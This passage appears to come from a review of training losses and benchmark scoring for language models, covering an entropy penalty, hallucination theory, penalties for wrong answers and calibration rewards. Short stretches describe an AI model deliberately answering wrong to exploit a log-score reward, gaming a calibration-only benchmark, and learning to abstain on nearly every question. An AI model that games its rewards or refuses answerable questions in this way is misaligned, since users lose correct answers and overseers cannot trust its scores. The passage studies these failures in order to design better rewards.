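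On each question, a rival model assigns probability 5/8 to one correct answer, 1/8 to the other and 1/4 to the wrong one. Either correct answer can be the one with 5/8, and the choice can differ between questions. If every training question appears only once, some rival model therefore assigns 5/8 to the expert's answer on every training question.

| Model | Loss on the training answers | Expected loss on new questions | Share of sampled answers that are wrong |
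|---|---|---|---|
| True model | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0% |
| Best-fitting rival | 0.470 | 1.275 | 25% |

Minimising the training loss selects the rival, which puts a quarter of its probability on a wrong answer. Adding more training questions doesn't help if every question is different.

This is a form of overfitting, as the expected loss on new questions shows, though the paper's argument doesn't include that loss. The rival can't predict which correct answer the expert will give next, so a developer who compared the two models on held-out questions would choose the true one. The rival's most probable answer is also always correct, so a user who takes that answer instead of a random draw would see no errors.

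#### The entropy penalty

The true model gives some probability to two answers and the rival to three. A penalty on that number makes the true model win once each additional answer costs more than 0.223, the difference in training loss. But gradient descent can't minimise a count, so Dhanakshirur and colleagues use entropy instead, which is low when a few options have most of the probability. For each token of the training answer, the loss is

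−ln p + λH, with H = −Σᵥ pᵥ ln pᵥ,

where p is the probability of the token in the training answer, pᵥ is the probability of token v, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the three-answer example, applied to whole answers, the entropies are 0.693 and 0.900, and the true model wins if λ is above about 1.08.

The paper proves that a related loss finds a model with an error rate as low as desired, given enough examples. The penalty has to grow with the number of examples and approach a pure count of the possible answers. The proof also assumes that

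- the expert is always right;
- the expert's own probabilities are among the models considered;
- the models differ in only finitely many ways as to which answers they consider possible;
- every probability that isn't zero is above some fixed minimum.

Even for the three-answer example, the formula requires about 980,000 examples to guarantee an error rate below 10% with 95% certainty. For a language model, it guarantees nothing useful. A softmax gives every text some probability, so the count is the same for all models, and the minimum probability is extremely small. Dhanakshirur and colleagues acknowledge that the formula requires far more data than anyone could obtain.

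The case for the method therefore rests on its test results. The tests used Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on 1,000 problems from GSM8K (school mathematics), 300 from MBPP (short Python programs) and 1,000 from MATH. The table compares cross-entropy with the best penalty tested. "Top answer" means the model takes the most likely token at each step.

| Task | Parameters | Top answer: cross-entropy | Top answer: with penalty | Sampled answer: cross-entropy | Sampled answer: with penalty |
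|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.5 billion | 49.1% | 58.2% | 38.3% | 57.3% |
| MBPP | 1.5 billion | 52.7% | 57.1% | 42.2% | 52.4% |
| MATH | 7 billion | 42.0% | 47.2% | 37.0% | 46.8% |

The gains are about twice as large for sampled answers as for the top answer, which the theory would suggest. But part of that difference may arise only because a model with lower entropy behaves as if it sampled at a lower temperature. The gains in the top answer can't come from temperature, which never changes the most likely token. The counterexample doesn't explain them either, because the rival's top answer in it is always right.

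The best penalty strength varied from 1 on MBPP to 8 on GSM8K, and choosing it on the test problems slightly inflates the method's results. Another possible explanation is that the penalty preserves skills the models already had. These Qwen2.5 models had already been trained extensively on instructions and mathematics, and the paper compares the penalty only with cross-entropy fine-tuning, not with the models before fine-tuning.

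Dhanakshirur and colleagues also trained the smaller model on GSM8K's final answers alone, so each problem had only one acceptable output. The penalty then brought no reliable gain, and at λ = 8 it cut accuracy from 11.2% to 5.6%. This fits their explanation, but the control removed the reasoning as well as the alternative solutions, so either change could explain the result.

### Why the two remedies push confidence in opposite directions

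DCO stops raising the probability of an answer once many attempts would probably find it, while the entropy penalty concentrates probability further. Ousherovitch and Tewari worked on both, in papers published five months apart. An example with two candidate answers, one with an 80% chance of being right and the other with a 20% chance, shows how both remedies can make sense. For each loss, the table gives the best probability to assign to the likelier answer and how often the resulting model would succeed.

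| Loss | Probability of the likelier answer | Right with one attempt | Right at least once in 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with entropy penalty, λ = 1 | 0.95 | 77% | 92% |
| Cross-entropy | 0.80 | 68% | 99.4% |
| DCO, N = 16 | 0.52 | 51% | 99.999% |

Probability on the less likely answer is usually wasted when the model gets one attempt, but it can help when the model gets 16 attempts and a checker. A wrong answer then uses only a little computation, while an answer the model never tries can't succeed.

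A developer whose users see a single answer therefore has reason to try the entropy penalty, especially if the training set shows only one of many acceptable solutions. DCO suits a system with a reliable checker and a known budget of attempts, such as a theorem prover, and its N should be close to that budget. If the budget varies, cross-entropy with fewer passes through the data is a reasonable compromise. Chen and colleagues' first model, trained for one pass, had the highest pass@256 of the four with the loss unchanged.

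Programming problems often have many correct answers and also allow many attempts, because a system can test each program before showing it to the user. Dhanakshirur and colleagues measured only single attempts and leave open whether the penalty helps when a system can make several. Their counterexample suggests that the penalty would matter less. The rival model is wrong a quarter of the time on one attempt, but at least one of four attempts is right 99.6% of the time.

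## Language models that guess instead of abstaining

Someone who asks a chatbot for a person's birthday gets one answer and often can't check it, whereas a programmer can test many candidate programs and keep one that passes. A wrong date can therefore be worse than "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong.

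Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues explain them with two separate arguments. The first is that minimising cross-entropy on text produces a model that makes up facts it hasn't learned. The second is that most tests of language models give no credit for abstaining, so developers have little reason to train models to stop guessing.

### From writing statements to judging them

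In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. No label marks any statement as true or false. Kalai and colleagues nevertheless connect a pretrained model's errors to a classification problem, in which half the examples are valid statements drawn as they occur in the training text and half are errors drawn uniformly at random. The language model serves as the classifier. It accepts a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. With |V| as the number of valid statements, they prove that

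error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in classifying − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the statements the classifier accepts and those statements' share of the text.

Suppose the text consists only of birthdays, for 1,000 people who come up equally often. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. A model has learned 800 of the birthdays and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for each of the other 200 people. Each statement about those 200 has a probability of 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000, so the classifier rejects all of them, including the 200 true ones. Those true statements make up 10% of the classification examples. The formula gives a minimum error rate in writing of 20% − 0.3% − 0 = 19.7%. The model's actual rate is 19.9%.

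The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. If the classifier accepts a false statement, the model writes that statement at least twice as often as it appears among the classification examples. If the classifier rejects true statements, the model gives each of them very little probability. But a model with a small δ still gives the rejected statements about the right total probability, and most of it has to go to false statements because they are far more numerous.

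#### Why cross-entropy favours the guess

Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the slope of the cross-entropy when all the probabilities above the threshold grow by a common factor and the total is rescaled to 1. If δ is not close to zero, a simple adjustment would lower the loss, so training should make that adjustment. They call a small δ a weak form of calibration. This is calibration to the text, in that the model writes statements above the threshold about as often as people do. The model may still not be right as often as its stated confidence implies.

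A model that answered "I don't know" about the 200 people would make no errors, but its δ would be 20%, because the text in this example never contains that reply. It would also have a higher average loss. When a new document gives one of the missing birthdays, the guessing model has a loss of ln 365, or 5.9, on the date, while a model that puts 99% on "I don't know" and spreads the rest over the dates has a loss of 10.5. A user who wants to avoid false dates would still choose the model that says "I don't know".

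### Facts that appear once

Real text doesn't come with a list of what it leaves out, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate this. The share of examples whose fact appears exactly once approximates the chance that the next fact will be entirely new. If many birthdays appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all. For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues prove that with at least 99% probability,

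error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of the N training examples whose fact appears once, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the error rate on birthdays is guaranteed to be at least 18.9% with a billion examples and at least 7.7% with a million. The bound uses the facts that appear once to estimate how many are missing from the training data. The model may well have memorised the facts that appear once.

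The 2025 theorem assumes that the training text has no errors and that each fact can be written in only one way. Kalai and colleagues expect models to make more errors without those assumptions. The theorem also takes the set of errors as given. An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, had no separate notion of truth, as *Innovation* (2026) points out. It counted a statement as a fact only if it could occur in the documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true.

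Missing facts don't account for every hallucination. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, although the question contains the answer. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, counts letters reliably. Rarity is a weaker explanation for invented references, since most publications are mentioned several times. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the paper, that neural networks store references less reliably than databases do.

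Hallucination is not inevitable in a finished product. A program that answered a fixed set of questions from a database and replied "I don't know" to all others would never hallucinate. Developers can also train a model further after pretraining, using objectives other than cross-entropy on text.

### Tests that give nothing for "I don't know"

The second argument would hold even if pretraining were perfect. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and none for anything else, even an answer with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies from 1 to 10, but under its instructions an abstention could score 3 or 4 and a reply with factual errors 5 or 6.

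*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the research, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Result on SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it was wrong nearly three times as often. Only 24% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 46% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

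The two models differ in more than their willingness to guess, so the table alone doesn't show why o4-mini had the higher accuracy. The 2026 paper has better evidence. In its own run, GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0% of the questions and o4-mini on 20.6%. When Kalai and colleagues told both models that only right answers earned credit and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and scored 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini. Its lower accuracy without that instruction therefore came from abstaining, not from knowing less. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini answered about 62 more questions per hundred but got only about six more right.

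A review of scoring rules can't establish how much hallucination these tests cause. Training experiments provide more direct evidence about incentives. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that rewarding a model only for right answers quickly drove abstention to nearly zero. The model still abstained a meaningful amount when the reward was 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

### Charging for wrong answers

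Kalai and colleagues propose that tests subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, give one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know". If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when p is above t. This is selective classification with a threshold derived from the cost of an error.

| Threshold t | Penalty | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
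|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The 2025 paper gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3, the figure in the 2026 version.

On OpenAI's SimpleQA figures, gpt-5-thinking-mini overtakes o4-mini once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 0.04 points. With a penalty of 1, it scores −4 per hundred questions and o4-mini scores −51. Both would score higher by never answering, so a user who weighs errors this way is better off asking neither model on questions this hard.

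Some school exams have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues build on this by proposing to state the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. They also want developers to build such penalties into the main benchmarks, because a few separate hallucination tests can't outweigh dozens that reward guessing.

They tested the proposal on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with four models. They also tried a simple safeguard against hallucination, in which a model answers twice, compares the answers and abstains if they disagree.

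| Model | Accuracy, no rubric | Same, with safeguard | Score, stated penalty of 1 | Same, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer would reject the safeguard for every model if they looked only at accuracy, but adopt it if they looked at the penalised score. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they were answering many questions they should have abstained from.

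Kalai and colleagues also report that the safeguard helped when the stated penalty was zero. That result is weaker evidence, because in this case they replaced the safeguard with a procedure that picks the better of the two answers and never abstains. The ranking can reverse even when the penalty isn't stated, since the safeguard also raised every model's score under an unstated penalty of 1. Stating the penalty let the models adapt, which raised GPT-5's score without the safeguard from 0.05 to 0.18.

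### Rewards for calibrated confidence

A developer can also change the reward used in training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason about a question, answer it, analyse its own uncertainty and then state a confidence q between 0 and 1. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)².

The second term is the Brier score. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.36 when the model reports q = 0.6 and 0.20 when it claims certainty (q = 1). In general, the expected reward is highest when q equals the true probability p, and that maximum is p². Because p² rises with p, the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

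The choice of scoring rule matters. If the log score replaces the Brier score, the reward is c + ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero then earns exactly 0, while an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.693, or −0.193, on average. The model would therefore earn more by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Rewarding only calibration has the same flaw under either rule. Damani and colleagues prove that the combined reward avoids this problem with the Brier score and other suitably bounded proper scoring rules.

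Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, was trained on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. One or both of those paragraphs were removed from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The table also shows averages over six other question sets, including ones on mathematics and general knowledge.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: calibration error |
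|---|---|---|---|---|
| None after pretraining | 39.7% | 53% | 53.3% | 40% |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 37% | 53.9% | 46% |
| Same, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 7% | 53.9% | 24% |
| Right answers plus Brier score | 62.1% | 3% | 56.2% | 21% |

On HotpotQA, the new reward lowered accuracy by about one point and almost eliminated the calibration error. With training on 15,000 mathematics problems, the new reward gave 72.7% accuracy and a 10% calibration error, compared with 72.9% and 26% for the ordinary reward.

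The comparison with the ordinary reward favours the method, because the model trained with that reward was not trained to state a confidence. The separate confidence model is a stronger baseline. It did nearly as well as the method on HotpotQA and equally well on mathematics, but it requires a second large model and did less well on unfamiliar questions. Damani and colleagues also tried asking for an analysis of uncertainty without the new reward, which lowered the calibration error on HotpotQA only from 37% to 34%.

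Abstention also requires higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. On HotpotQA, a right answer had a 69% chance of getting a higher confidence than a wrong one, where random confidences would give 50%. On mathematics, the chance was 67%, compared with 78% for the separate model. Any threshold would therefore withhold many right answers and let many wrong ones through. On unfamiliar questions, the model could also give high confidence to several contradictory answers.

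#### Paying the model to abstain

Other methods reward abstention itself. *KARL* (2026) shows how scoring correct answers 1, abstentions 0 and wrong answers −1 can teach a model to abstain too much. GRPO, the standard training method in this work, favours attempts that score above the average for their question. Suppose that out of eight attempts, six are wrong and two abstain. The average is −0.75, so GRPO favours both abstentions. Such groups dominate early in training, when the model rarely finds the right answer, so it can learn to abstain on nearly everything before it learns to answer. Once every attempt abstains, the rewards are all equal and training can't reverse this.

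The size of the reward for abstaining therefore needs care. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

### Refusals and thresholds

A model that abstains often may be honest but unhelpful. In the SimpleQA experiment, the safeguard removed 13 of Grok 4's right answers per hundred questions. Someone who can check a suggestion in seconds would rather have had those answers, and users who meet too many refusals may switch to a model that guesses. Neither Kalai and colleagues nor Damani and colleagues measured how users react. About nine in ten of GPT-5-mini's extra guesses were wrong, which suggests that users lose little from some refusals, but that depends on how well a model chooses when to refuse. A less specific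 answer, such as "sometime in autumn" instead of an invented date, can be a good compromise.

No single confidence threshold for answering suits everyone, because some errors do more harm than others. A wrong capacity limit for a lift, for example, does more harm than an invented meaning for an acronym. If a test doesn't state its penalty for wrong answers, a model tuned for one threshold will score lower than some other model when the test uses a different threshold. If the test does state the penalty, one model could score best at every threshold by abstaining more as the penalty rises. *TIAR* (2026) describes a training method based on the same idea, in which the user supplies a risk level t and the reward for abstaining is 2t − 1. If right and wrong answers earn 1 and −1, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above t.

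Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a threshold. Damani and colleagues' approach partly avoids this problem because the model states a probability, and each user or application can decide what to do with it. But some people ignore low-confidence warnings, and withholding the answer may be safer for them.

A benchmark that scores only confidence is also easy to game. A model can get a calibration error of zero by answering every question wrong and reporting 0% confidence each time. If it reported 0% confidence but answered every question correctly, it would have the worst possible calibration error despite never hallucinating.

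### How newer benchmarks score abstention

Some prominent evaluations now penalize wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, tests models on difficult factual questions. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero when the benchmark launched in November 2025. Anthropic's reports on its models have used a similar net score. Both scores subtract as much for a wrong answer as they add for a right one (a penalty of 1), so they favour answering at any confidence above 50%.

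The penalty changes rankings among leading models. According to *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on these questions in spring 2026, at 57%, but its net score of 20 ranked third, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (33) and Claude Opus 4.7 (26). Its accuracy and net score imply that GPT-5.5 answered about 37% of the questions wrong and abstained on only about 6%.

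Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes it as the share of answers that are wrong, and reports a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. But the model's accuracy of 54% and net score of 13 imply that 41% of its responses were wrong and 5% were abstentions. The 88% fits only if the rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, or about 41 out of 46.

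By late 2026, the lowest rate had fallen to 4%, for Gemini 4 Argon, followed by 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+, according to Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*. A 4% rate means that Gemini 4 Argon abstained about 96% of the time when it didn't have the right answer. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero, so the rate means little without the model's accuracy.

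The firm's overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, combines the two. Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, lists the weights in version 5.0 as 10% for accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% for the "non-hallucination rate", presumably 100% minus the hallucination rate. If a model gets half the questions right and abstains on the rest, answering a few more raises its total under these weights only if those answers have a better than even chance of being right. If the model instead gets half right and a quarter wrong, and abstains on the remaining quarter, the chance has to be above about two thirds. If only accuracy counted, any chance above zero would be enough to raise the total.
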